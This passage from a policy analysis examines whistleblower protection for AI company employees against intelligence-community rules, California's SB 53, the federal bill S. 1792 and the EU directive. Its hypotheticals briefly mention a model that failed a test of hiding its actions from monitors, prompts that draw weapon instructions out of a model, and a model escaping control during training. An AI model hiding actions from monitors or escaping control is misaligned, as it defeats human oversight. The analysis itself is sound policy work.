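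In April 2015, a CIA officer whom court papers call James Pars complained that managers had punished him for reporting that his base chief in a war zone exposed staff to rocket fire on unnecessary errands. About 630 days later, the CIA's inspector general had still not ruled. Pars could not ask for an external panel, his only appeal, because there was no decision for it to review, so he sued. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PPD-19 creates no right to sue, The Daily Beast reported.

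*Egan* matters little for most AI workers, because a company has no constitutional authority over secrets. It could matter to engineers on classified contracts. If an agency revoked an engineer's clearance and the company then dismissed the engineer for lacking one, the company could argue that the lost clearance was a legitimate, independent reason for the dismissal. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 expressly empowers a court to review the agency's decision.

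### One successful claim in 190

In October 2016, the ICIG's office began checking whether agencies were handling reprisal claims properly. Six inspectors, three of them on loan from other agencies, interviewed staff and collected manuals and case data from five large agencies and the DNI's office. They never published a report, but The Daily Beast obtained unclassified memos from the inspection.

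The six offices received 190 claims of reprisal from 2010 through 2016. They investigated 61 and ruled 57 of those unsubstantiated. They found for the employee once, in a case at the Defense Intelligence Agency that took 742 days. The remaining three investigations had no reported outcome, and one complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

| Agency | Claims | Investigated | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
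| CIA | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| National Security Agency | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| The other three offices together | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Total | 190 | 61 | 32% |

One success in 190 claims is about 0.5 percent, but the fairer figure is one in 61, or 1.6 percent, because the other 129 claims were never investigated. The CIA sent 21 of its 62 claims to other offices instead, mainly the one that deals with discrimination, and the memos do not show how those claims ended. The count also includes claims from more than two years before PPD-19, when the specific ban did not exist.

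A low success rate could reflect mistaken claims rather than agencies rejecting good ones, since employees who lose a promotion may sincerely but wrongly blame an earlier complaint. The inspectors' findings about procedure are stronger evidence of a problem. Agencies had no clear standard for reprisal investigations, and their inspectors general were unsure what standard of proof applied. Offices measured their success mainly by the money they saved, but a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees. Rob Johnson, a former deputy head of the ICIG's office, confirmed that some offices had not interviewed witnesses they should have, and that others had taken no action.

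The inspection ended in April 2017, after Wayne Stone, the acting ICIG, learned that one of the six inspectors, Pars, had sued the CIA over his own reprisal claim without telling his superiors. Stone removed him, and the next day halted the whole project and locked away its files. The conflict of interest was real, and one source told The Daily Beast that Pars had written the memo with the harshest conclusion. That is a reason to discount the memo's opinions, but much less reason to distrust a count of cases, which anyone with the files could repeat. Johnson thought that a single inspector could hardly have contaminated it. According to notes of a planning meeting, the office's general counsel had pushed in the other direction, urging a quick review that would affirm that PPD-19 was working.

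Later public evidence is more limited. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) covered the same six offices but reported on complaints of every kind and gave no success rate for reprisal claims. It examined a selection of reprisal files and found that three offices had not consistently documented keeping complainants informed. Four of the six aimed to finish investigations within 180 days. In 2017, GAO had also recommended that the Defense Department's inspector general check whether the department's intelligence agencies were applying the right standard of proof. The inspector general signed an agreement with those agencies in July 2019 to carry out those checks.

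Some claims have succeeded since, including the Navy clearance case that the DoD Office of Inspector General upheld in 2024. The ICIG must report each year to the DNI and the intelligence committees on what external panels decided and how agency heads responded. The law does not require the office to publish that report, so an employee deciding whether to speak up may find no success rate more recent than the one from the abandoned inspection.

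### The case of George Ellard

Few employees have reached a panel. Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases* reported that, early on, the ICIG sent two rejected claims back to the CIA and the Pentagon for a second investigation. The Project On Government Oversight's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation* reported that by December 2016 the office had received about 18 requests for review and convened one panel.

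That panel judged a retaliation claim against George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general. An NSA employee had reported what they saw as wasteful spending on a conference. Ellard's office later passed the employee over for a job in its investigations branch, and the employee claimed this was retaliation. John Crane, the former Pentagon official who made the allegations about Thomas Drake's case, told Government Executive that he had handled the complaint when it arrived. He alleged that others in the Pentagon inspector general's office then revealed the employee's identity to Ellard.

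The Pentagon inspector general investigated and could not substantiate the claim. The employee appealed to the ICIG, Charles McCullough, who convened the panel but withdrew from it because he had once worked for Ellard. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Treasury and the CIA took the case. They interviewed witnesses themselves and concluded in May 2016, after eight months, that Ellard had retaliated. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, then proposed firing him.

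At that point the process seemed to have succeeded against a powerful official. Government Executive's *Intel Community Watchdog Reports Steady Rise in Whistleblower Activity* (2017) reported in January that the panel had backed the whistleblower, that Ellard had lost his post, and that requests for external review had risen to 11.

But Ellard had appealed to the Secretary of Defense, who had the final word on his dismissal. *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (Eddington, 2017) reports that Ash Carter left that office in January 2017 without deciding the appeal. In July the Pentagon confirmed that Ellard still worked for the NSA. His lawyer then explained why in a statement reproduced in the Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017). The office of an Assistant Secretary of Defense had reviewed the claim, concluded that Ellard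 played no part in the hiring decision, and dismissed the panel's evidence of a retaliatory motive as "circumstantial and speculative". Ellard was teaching at the National War College, where he had held a post since before the panel's review.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because neither the panel's report nor the Pentagon's memo is public, and the quotations from the memo come from Ellard's lawyer. Two reviews inside the Defense Department favoured Ellard, and the only outside review went against him. The memo also gave weight to his long career and excellent performance ratings, which may support his credibility but do not rebut the panel's evidence.

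Ellard was entitled to contest his dismissal, as any employee should be, but his appeal reopened the question of whether he had retaliated at all. The external panel is meant to be the last independent review of a claim, and its procedures do not provide for a department to retry the facts afterward. The Project On Government Oversight could not find out whether the NSA gave the employee who brought the claim any remedy. According to an investigator at the Government Accountability Project, the case also made inspectors general more wary of the process because they had expected the first defendant to be a manager, not an inspector general.

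### What a California court can order

A covered employee with a claim under SB 53 goes straight to court. The employee must first show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The frontier developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even without the report, for "legitimate, independent reasons". An intelligence panel applies the same test to a dismissal, but under SB 53 a judge applies it and the company must obey the ruling.

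SB 53, a California law, is most useful in the first weeks after a dismissal because it lets a covered employee ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that lasts while the case continues. Courts usually want the person asking to show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Under SB 53, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider how the punishment might frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. It does not stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated, so a company that can point to a leak or poor work may still be able to dismiss them.

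SB 53 is less clear about money. Apart from legal fees, the section mentions no payment, such as damages or back pay, to an employee who wins. LawAI believes an employee who sued would be entitled to damages. It is probably right, because SB 53 preserves every other remedy under state law and California courts have long allowed damages for dismissals that violate public policy. An employee would still have to win that argument before being sure of recovering lost salary.

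The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is no more than 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. LawAI traces the penalty to section 1102.5, which SB 53 left unchanged. Since 2024 the money has gone to the employee. An employee who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law might not receive it, because the penalty is for breaches of section 1102.5.

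SB 53 also does not address arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Many employment contracts require it, and federal law generally prevents states from banning such terms. An arbitrator would apply the same burden of proof, but the proceedings would usually be closed to the public, with almost no right of appeal.

### The Labor Department and the federal bills

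S. 1792, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make forced arbitration unenforceable for these claims, which only Congress can reliably do. Under the bill, a worker first complains to the Secretary of Labor. If the department has issued no final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can start again in federal court, with a jury. Under these rules, Pars would have had that option after six months.

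S. 1792 borrows its procedure from a whistleblower law for airline workers. The department investigates and can order the employer to take the worker back at once, even if the employer objects and asks for a hearing. The burden of proof is the same as in SB 53 and in Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law that protects people who report corporate fraud. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that workers suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to its decision. Courts would probably read the bill the same way.

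A worker who wins must receive:

- the old job, with the seniority they would have had;
- twice the back pay owed, with interest;
- compensatory damages, including legal and expert-witness fees;
- any other appropriate remedy.

Workers could easily miss the deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, which they must do before they can go to court. S. 1792 gives them up to six years to go to court, or three from when they learned the important facts. But the airline law allows only 90 days for the Labor Department complaint, and the bill sets no different limit. A researcher who spent four months negotiating a departure could lose the claim. Congress dealt with the same problem under Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010 by extending the deadline from 90 days to 180, and it could write a similar extension into S. 1792.

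The Labor Department would also tell the employer and everyone else named in the complaint about it, so someone who reported a danger anonymously would give up that anonymity by claiming a remedy.

The Grassley-Coons amendment would offer nearly the same remedies. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment, S. 1792 and the Great American AI Act draft would all bar arbitration clauses that workers sign before a dispute arises.

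### How often workers win at the Labor Department

Better procedures have not always meant that workers win. In a study published in 2007, the law professor Richard Moberly examined all of the more than 700 decisions that the Labor Department made on Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims in the law's first three years. Scholars had praised the law as among the most protective in the world, but workers won only 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 percent of those that went on to a hearing. Moberly blamed officials for reading the law narrowly and sometimes misapplying it.

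These figures are only a rough guide to what would happen under S. 1792. They are two decades old, and the 2010 amendments and *Murray* have since made such claims easier to bring and to prove. They also count only formal decisions, so they miss workers who settled, and a company that fears a public hearing may pay well to avoid one. The gap between the Labor Department's 3.6 percent and the 1.6 percent from the intelligence inspection doesn't show that the Labor Department is fairer, because the two groups of claims may have differed in strength. Both figures do suggest that an investigating office, in either system, will reject most of the claims it receives. A worker whom the Labor Department turns down can still get a hearing before a judge, whereas an intelligence employee can only ask for a panel review.

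### A researcher out of work for a year

A hypothetical AI researcher earns $400,000 a year and holds $2 million in unsold equity, of which $1.2 million has vested and $800,000 would vest evenly over the next two years. The company dismisses the researcher for warning a federal agency about a dangerous model. The researcher spends a year out of work and then wins a retaliation claim.

| Loss | S. 1792 | SB 53, for a covered employee |
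|---|---|---|
| $400,000 in salary | $800,000, plus interest | Probably $400,000, if the court allows damages |
| The job | Reinstatement | Reinstatement by injunction, possibly within weeks |
| $400,000 of equity that would have vested during the year | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| $1.2 million of vested equity, if the company cancels it | Probably recoverable, at a disputed value | Possibly recoverable, at a disputed value |
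| A missed chance to sell shares | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Legal fees | Yes | At the court's discretion |

S. 1792 clearly doubles the researcher's lost salary, from $400,000 to $800,000. If the researcher had earned $100,000 elsewhere during the year, a court would normally subtract that first, leaving $300,000 to double. The larger uncertainty is whether "back pay" includes equity. If it does, the $400,000 in shares that would have vested also doubles, and the award rises from $800,000 to $1.6 million. A court might instead restore those shares once, as part of returning the researcher to the same position, or decide their value is too speculative to award.

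Under SB 53, early reinstatement could be worth more to the researcher than damages. If a court ordered the company to reinstate the researcher after two months, the lost salary would be about $67,000 and most of the equity would keep vesting. If the court refused, the researcher might recover $400,000 at the end of the case, half of what S. 1792 guarantees.

An intelligence employee who lost a year's pay in the same way could win a panel's recommendation and still receive nothing.

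The chance of winning matters as much as the size of the award. At the 3.6 percent win rate from the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, an $800,000 award would be worth about $29,000 on average to someone deciding whether to file. A researcher with good evidence should expect much better odds, and might settle. But a person deciding whether to report a danger does not yet know what evidence of retaliation there will be.

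Vested equity is the hardest part to protect. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which gives the researcher a good argument that the company may not cancel shares after a dismissal, as OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit agreements. The company can also cause a loss without cancelling shares, because it controls the tender offers in which staff sell their shares for cash. If it excludes the researcher from one tender offer and the price is 30 percent lower at the next, the vested shares lose $360,000 in value. To recover that money, the researcher would have to prove that the exclusion was retaliation and that they would have sold.

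Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add one sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of unlawful retaliation. That would settle whether the researcher has a claim when the company cancels the $1.2 million. It would not by itself cover exclusion from a tender offer, or specify whether a court should value the shares on the day of the dismissal, at the last sale or on the day of judgment. If the company's valuation doubled during a long case, the choice of date could change the award by more than the researcher's lost salary.

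## Disclosure to the press when official routes fail

An employee who gets no answer from the official channels, or expects none, can still go to a journalist. Federal law protects many civil servants who do this with unclassified information, but not intelligence employees who disclose classified information. SB 53 does not protect AI workers who go to the press.

People often use "leak" and "whistleblowing" loosely, but the argument about the press depends on keeping three things apart:

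- An authorised report goes to someone whom the law or the employer has approved, such as a manager, a regulator or an inspector general.
- A leak gives confidential information to someone who has no permission to receive it, for any reason.
- A last-resort disclosure is a leak that exposes a serious danger or wrongdoing after official routes have failed, or when they are closed.

American law treats a last-resort disclosure of classified information like any other leak. The European Union protects some last-resort disclosures of company information, under conditions that Congress or California could copy.

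### Snowden's account and the government's answer

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA as a contractor, first for Dell and then for Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post began publishing secret documents he had given to journalists. The first showed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. Snowden had already flown to Hong Kong, and he went on to Russia, which gave him asylum.

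In *Edward Snowden’s Written Testimony to the European Parliament*, Snowden (2014) said he had first reported the programmes to "more than ten distinct officials", none of whom acted. He said colleagues had warned him not to "rock the boat" because of what had happened to Thomas Drake, William Binney and Kirk Wiebe. He added that contractors like him had "no proper channels".

The NSA's *Statement in response to recent allegations* (2014) said the agency had found only one relevant email. In that email, sent in April 2013, Snowden asked the agency's lawyers about a training slide that seemed to rank presidential orders equally with Acts of Congress. A lawyer replied that an order cannot override a statute, and Snowden did not write back. The agency said his email raised a legal question and was not a complaint.

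VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* drew on hundreds of internal documents, obtained through a lawsuit, that revealed two more contacts between Snowden and the NSA's compliance staff. They also showed that a senior official had apologized to the agency's director for missing them. In one contact, Snowden helped with a technical problem. In the other, he complained that a training test contained trick questions. Hennessey (2016), in *VICE's Vice*, argued that neither had anything to do with objections to surveillance. Hennessey had worked in the NSA's legal office at the time, and one of the VICE article's authors ran a blog with funding from a foundation on whose board Snowden sat, but the documents support Hennessey on this point.

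Written records cannot rule out conversations that nobody documented, as one NSA official admitted internally. Some colleagues remembered discussing the Constitution and online privacy with Snowden, but none described him objecting to a particular NSA programme. Snowden declined to answer VICE's detailed questions.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the committee adopted unanimously, found no evidence that Snowden had raised concerns about the legality or morality of intelligence work with any official, and concluded that he "was not a whistleblower". The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a future trial, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The review dated the conversation about trick questions to June 2012, whereas the compliance officer in VICE's documents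 placed it in April 2013. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions. The Intercept was co-founded by Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who had received Snowden's documents.

There is good evidence, then, that Snowden made no formal complaint about surveillance. His claim to have told ten officials informally remains unproven.

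### A contractor's protection in 2013

The committee also argued that existing rules would have protected Snowden from retaliation. It relied on three:

- The ICWPA let contractors take urgent concerns to Congress, but the committee conceded that the Act did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. The lawyer David Colapinto (2016), in *House Intel Claim that Snowden Had Whistleblower Protection Is False and Misleading*, attacked the committee for citing it as protection.
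- A 1982 Defense Department regulation told senior officials to ensure that nobody suffered for reporting questionable intelligence activities. The committee read it as covering contractors, and an official in the ICIG's office agreed.
- A statute on defence contractors barred reprisals for reporting lawbreaking related to a contract. The committee acknowledged that Snowden had made no claim of that kind.

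The regulation is the committee's best evidence, but it bound the Defense Department, and Snowden worked for a private company. Robert Litt, then the DNI's general counsel, told VICE News that the government could not alter a contractor's relationship with the firm that employed him. PPD-19 did not protect contractors' jobs either. Amendments to the contractor statute that took effect in July 2013, a month after the first stories appeared, excluded people working for intelligence agencies.

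Snowden therefore did have a channel, contrary to his claim, but he was largely right that he could not count on keeping his job if he used it. The NSA had not explained the rules well. In March 2014 its director, Keith Alexander, had to ask colleagues whether a whistleblower procedure for contractors existed. That June, the inspector general's office corrected a draft statement saying that the office briefed new employees, because those briefings had not yet started.

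Better protection might not have prevented the leak. According to the committee, Snowden began copying documents in bulk in July 2012, and he contacted Greenwald that December, months before he emailed the lawyers. He also objected to programmes that the people designated to receive his complaints already knew about. A spokesman for Senator Ron Wyden told VICE News that agency leaders, inspectors general and the oversight committees had all known about mass surveillance, "but the problem was not fixed until it became public". Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. A ban on reprisal would have made it safer for Snowden to inform the committees but would not have given them a new reason to act.

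Voters could not judge their representatives' decision to accept the programmes because they did not know about it. This weakens the argument that a contractor had no right to overrule elected overseers who had considered the programmes.

### Why the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence

The Justice Department charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917. Under the Act's main provision, prosecutors must prove that a leaked document relates to the national defence and that the defendant wilfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it. If the defendant passed on information without a document, they must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

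None of these elements concerns the defendant's motive or the benefit to the public, so a judge can keep evidence about either from the jury. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval intelligence analyst who had sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a defence magazine. He argued that Congress had aimed the law at spies, but the court held that its wording covers anyone who gives such material to an unauthorised person, including a journalist. *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (Perry, 2014) found that the whistleblower protections in the ICWPA, PPD-19 and Title VI do not shield people from retaliation or criminal liability for disclosures to the media.

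Eric Holder was attorney general when the Justice Department charged Snowden. In 2016, after leaving office, he said that the leaks were illegal but had performed a public service by starting a debate. Public service is not a defense under the Espionage Act, so a jury that agreed with Holder on both points would still have to convict.

One reason to leave out a public interest defence is that an employee sees only part of a secret programme and may misjudge the harm of disclosure, which nobody can undo after publication. Another is that prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets to prove that harm at trial. Canada has nevertheless written a narrow defence into its secrecy law. It protects people permanently bound to secrecy who disclose a crime by an official, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. They must normally have gone first to a senior official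 and then to a review body, and waited a reasonable time for an answer. They may skip those steps only to prevent death or grievous injury.

Most AI employees face little risk under the Espionage Act, because ordinary company secrets are not national defence information. Criminal trade secret law is also hard to apply to a warning given to a newspaper, since prosecutors generally have to prove that the employee intended to benefit someone other than the secret's owner economically. A company can still dismiss the employee and sue for breach of contract or for disclosing a trade secret.

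### The argument for last-resort disclosure

The case for protecting such disclosures has three premises:

1. The danger is serious, and the employee has good evidence of it.
2. The employee tried the official routes and they failed, or those routes are closed.
3. The disclosure reveals no more than the public needs in order to understand the danger.

According to this argument, if all three are true, punishing the employee protects only the people who ignored the warning. The argument also assumes that publicity can reduce the danger, which is plausible when a company or agency can still change its decision.

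Most of the disagreement is over the second premise, that official routes have failed. A regulator who ignores a report has failed, but one who investigates it and reaches a different conclusion may be right. If disagreeing with the employee counted as failure, any employee could meet the condition for going to the press by filing a report and waiting for it to be rejected.

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, came close to meeting all three. In 2003, soon after warning marshals of a hijacking plot, the government planned to take them off certain overnight flights to save on hotels. MacLean asked a supervisor about the plan and then called an inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done. He then told a reporter about the plan. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision within 24 hours. It later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security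 v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the general whistleblower law could protect his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it, only an agency regulation.

Snowden's case is weaker on the third premise. The telephone-records order showed the public something important in a few pages. But the committee put the number of documents he removed at 1.5 million and found that the vast majority had nothing to do with individual privacy. Snowden said he let responsible journalists choose what to publish, in coordination with governments. This limited what the public saw, but he had still given secrets to people who had no clearance and no government system for protecting classified material.

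### Two AI employees

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model passed a test of whether it hides its actions from monitors. The engineer who ran the test knows that the model failed and that a manager changed the result. She reports this through the company's anonymous process and to California's Attorney General. Three months later the model is on sale and the company has not corrected the claim.

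Her evidence is good, but she would have to show why the failure is dangerous. She has tried two official routes, but the Attorney General has no duty to tell her whether anyone is investigating, so she cannot tell a slow inquiry from an abandoned report. She can easily meet the third premise by giving a reporter the true result and the test date without the model's code or the test questions. An AI employee is unlikely to have a much stronger case for last-resort disclosure.

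A second engineer finds a flaw that would let outsiders copy the model's weights, and the company ignores him. The details that prove his claim would also tell a thief what to do. On some invented figures:

| What he does | What follows | Chance of theft in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | The flaw remains, and thieves may find it | 10% |
| Publishes the details | The company repairs the flaw within a week, but thieves act first in 30% of cases | 30% |
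| Publishes only that the company has ignored a serious security warning | A 60% chance of an immediate repair; otherwise the attention raises the risk to 15% | 6% (0.4 × 15%) |

In this example, full disclosure is worse than silence, and a limited warning is better than both. But if the limited warning had only a 20 percent chance of producing a repair, the risk would be 12 percent (0.8 × 15%), and he should stay silent in public and keep trying officials.

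The same reasoning restricts disclosure even more when the evidence is a set of prompts that make a model explain how to build a biological weapon. The company may be able to block the prompts once they are public, but nobody can take back instructions that people have already obtained. An employee with that evidence needs a recipient who can examine it in secret. If every such recipient has failed, he can justify telling the public only that he gave a warning, when he gave it, and that nobody acted. Readers would have little means of checking his claim.

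### What the existing rules say about the press

| Law or proposal | Protection for going to the press |
|---|---|
| ICWPA, PPD-19 and Title VI | None |
| The 1989 Act, for most civil servants | Yes, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure |
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 | None; the press is not an approved recipient |
| S. 1792 and the Grassley-Coons amendment | None; the press is not an approved recipient |
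| Great American AI Act draft | Possibly, if courts apply the civil service rules to private workers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if the employee meets its conditions |

SB 53 and S. 1792 protect employees who report to certain listed recipients. Journalists are not among them, though neither text forbids speaking to the press. An engineer would therefore have a claim if her company fired her for telling the Attorney General about a false test result, but not if it fired her for telling a newspaper. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts also covers only protected disclosures, so a developer may still forbid staff to discuss a model's dangers with the press. Separate California law limits such terms when the subject is unlawful conduct in the workplace.

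The Great American AI Act draft might go further because it borrows from the law MacLean used. A company could reply that trade-secret statutes specifically prohibit the disclosure, an argument that was not available against MacLean.

### The European conditions

Under Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person who makes a public disclosure has protection in any of three situations:

- They reported to the authorities, either directly or after reporting inside the organisation, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authorities have three months, or six in justified cases.
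- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the wrongdoer or someone may destroy the evidence.

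Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, whistleblowers must also reasonably believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of the EU laws the directive covers, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. Their motives do not affect whether they are protected. The House Intelligence Committee's finding that Edward Snowden began his downloads two weeks after a reprimand would therefore be irrelevant under such a rule. The directive would still not have helped him, because it leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.

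If the first engineer worked in Paris and reported the false test result to the authorities on 1 March, she could normally go to a newspaper in June if they had not acted, or in September if they had good reason to need longer. If she had started with the company's own process, she might have waited another three months. AI companies can release a new model in less time than that, so employees with urgent warnings would depend on the second condition and risk a court later deciding that the danger was not imminent or manifest.

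The directive also shields a person who meets its conditions from liability for disclosing a trade secret, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The second engineer could not easily argue that publishing the details of the flaw was necessary. But the test protects people who make reasonable mistakes, and mistakenly disclosing weapon instructions or model weights could be catastrophic. An American version for AI would need to exclude disclosures of those materials, and of unrepaired security flaws, from protection, whatever the employee believed.

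### The companies' objections

LawAI explains why companies worry about a broad right to disclose. A rival could obtain model weights or research secrets by hiring someone with access to them, and developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. The House committee made the same point about Snowden, whose disclosures were available to Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean intelligence as well as to American voters.

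Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, reply that companies exaggerate the conflict. A company's method for testing a model may be a trade secret, but the finding that the model is dangerous often is not. They also found few cases in which a whistleblower had harmed a company by revealing its secrets, and in those the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. Their example is Theranos, where employees revealed that its blood-testing technology did not work. One of them, Tyler Shultz, was a source for the Wall Street Journal.

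Wilson and colleagues' other main reply is that employees can give secrets to the government in confidence. This supports authorised reports but not disclosure to the press, and they want the law to prohibit public disclosure of trade secrets. Their position is more cautious than the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, which would protect staff who publish confidential risk information after other processes have failed.

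A European-style right to disclose to the press, with dangerous technical material excluded, would answer most of the security objection. It would not fully answer the commercial objection, because a true report that a model failed a safety test can drive away a company's customers even if it contains no trade secret. Whistleblower law already accepts that harm when a regulator acts on a report and the public learns why.

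Companies would also keep some control over whether staff gained the right to go public, since the first condition allows it only if nobody has taken appropriate action. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that going to journalists anonymously might be the most effective response to an urgent concern, but who would have preferred a more direct and structured channel, if one existed.

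## Does the intelligence model fit AI companies?

In the intelligence system, employees may disclose secrets only to a few trusted recipients. Writers on AI whistleblowing have seldom asked whether AI companies should have the same arrangement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom appointed, based its discussion of AI protections on the 1989 Act for civil servants and mentioned intelligence employees only to note that they have a separate law. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew lessons for AI from 30 well-known whistleblowers, a fifth of them in intelligence, but did not propose copying the agencies' rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, borrowed more from intelligence practice, but for a hypothetical project in which the US government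 builds the most advanced AI.

None of these authors makes the full case for copying the intelligence system. A reconstruction of it has four premises:

1. AI employees, like intelligence employees, see dangers that outsiders cannot.
2. Disclosing those dangers openly can itself do harm.
3. A trusted recipient can examine the secrets without publishing them.
4. That recipient can get the danger corrected.

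If all four are true, the law should protect confidential reports to the trusted recipient and has little reason to protect disclosure to anyone else.

### Testing the premises

The claim that employees of AI companies see dangers that outsiders cannot is well supported. In a September 2026 letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what companies' models can do. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, unlike a secret surveillance programme, but some of the worst dangers arise before release. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a thief could steal a model that a company uses only internally, its developers could misuse it, or it could escape human control during training.

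Employees with access can still misjudge what they see. In *A Right to Warn*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja (2025) discussed a Google employee who believed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the claim ridiculous and said the test of "substantial and specific danger" exists to filter out such reports. He also conceded that the test might exclude an employee who has good evidence that a model is dangerous but cannot yet say what form the harm would take. These cases support having a recipient who can tell unfounded reports from well-supported but unspecific ones, and they do not undermine the first premise.

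The second premise, that open disclosure can do harm, applies to only some of what AI employees know. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who hosted the podcast, said that what private employees know is "not like classified information". Publishing model weights could do great harm, but reporting that a company misstated a test result usually would not. The premise therefore supports a confidential channel for dangerous details, but it doesn't justify, on safety grounds, letting a company fire someone for telling a newspaper about the misstatement.

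Rozenshtein would have preferred a law that also protected disclosures to the press. Bullock raised the common objection about trade secrets and added that employees can still tip off a newspaper anonymously. However, an employee whom the company identified would have no claim. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Such protection would be new for AI workers, but the 1989 Act already protects many civil servants who tell the press about unclassified dangers, as it did the air marshal Robert MacLean.

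Inspectors general show that the third premise can work in practice: a trusted recipient can examine secrets without publishing them. Their staff have security clearances, and they have a legal right to see their agencies' records. A body receiving reports from AI company employees would need clear authority to receive company secrets, and on the podcast Bullock pointed out a gap in S. 1792 here. The bill protects only a "lawful act", while the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. An engineer who gives the government trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law might have neither protection. Bullock thought a judge might excuse the engineer on public-policy grounds, as some courts did before the immunity existed.

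Congress dealt with a similar problem for intelligence employees in December 2024, when it declared that a report to the ICIG is authorised even if the person lacked clearance for the information. Congress could do the same for AI workers by adding a sentence to S. 1792 that authorises confidential reports of trade secrets to the government. This provision would be among the easiest parts of the intelligence system to copy.

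The fourth premise, that the recipient can get the danger corrected, is the weakest. Rozenshtein doubted that telling the government about a dangerous model was very useful when so few rules applied to it. Bullock agreed that the government "has no ability to do anything about anything", but thought it should start gathering information anyway.

That was in June 2025. A year later the government did act against a model, using export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Bullock objects that the government had to improvise with powers that were not designed for AI and may not have been lawful for this purpose. Congress could provide clearer powers. Each of the three main frontier AI bills would create a regulator in the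 Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The intelligence system does not fully satisfy the fourth premise either. The ICIG cannot order an agency to end a programme, and the intelligence committees may already know about the programme and approve of it, as they did with the bulk collection of telephone records. Beri and Baker found doubts about whether anyone would act on a report in 40 to 83 percent of their cases, a wide range because many cases lacked evidence either way. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent made their last one outside. Some may have gone outside because the first recipient did nothing. The sample exaggerates this pattern, though, because it came from lists of famous whistleblowers, which are unlikely to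 include people whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

On this analysis, the four premises justify giving AI employees a confidential channel, but not making it the only protected one, at least until its recipient has the power to fix the problems employees report.

### How far AI companies resemble intelligence agencies

AI employees have some advantages over intelligence employees. They can usually sue over a reprisal or move to a rival company, and their employer cannot classify a document or revoke a security clearance. Rozenshtein notes that California strongly restricts noncompete agreements, which makes it easier to change jobs. But Ganz and Koch note that many AI workers are not US citizens and can lose their visas if the company fires them. They recommend letting such workers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report. Beri and Baker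 add that the industry is small and close-knit, so a whistleblower may suffer socially even after finding another job.

In other ways AI employees are worse off. The ICIG's powers come from statute, whereas a company's compliance team has only the powers that management and the board give it. The intelligence committees also oversee secret programmes continuously, so they have some background for judging a complaint. No committee of Congress has comparable knowledge of what happens inside AI companies.

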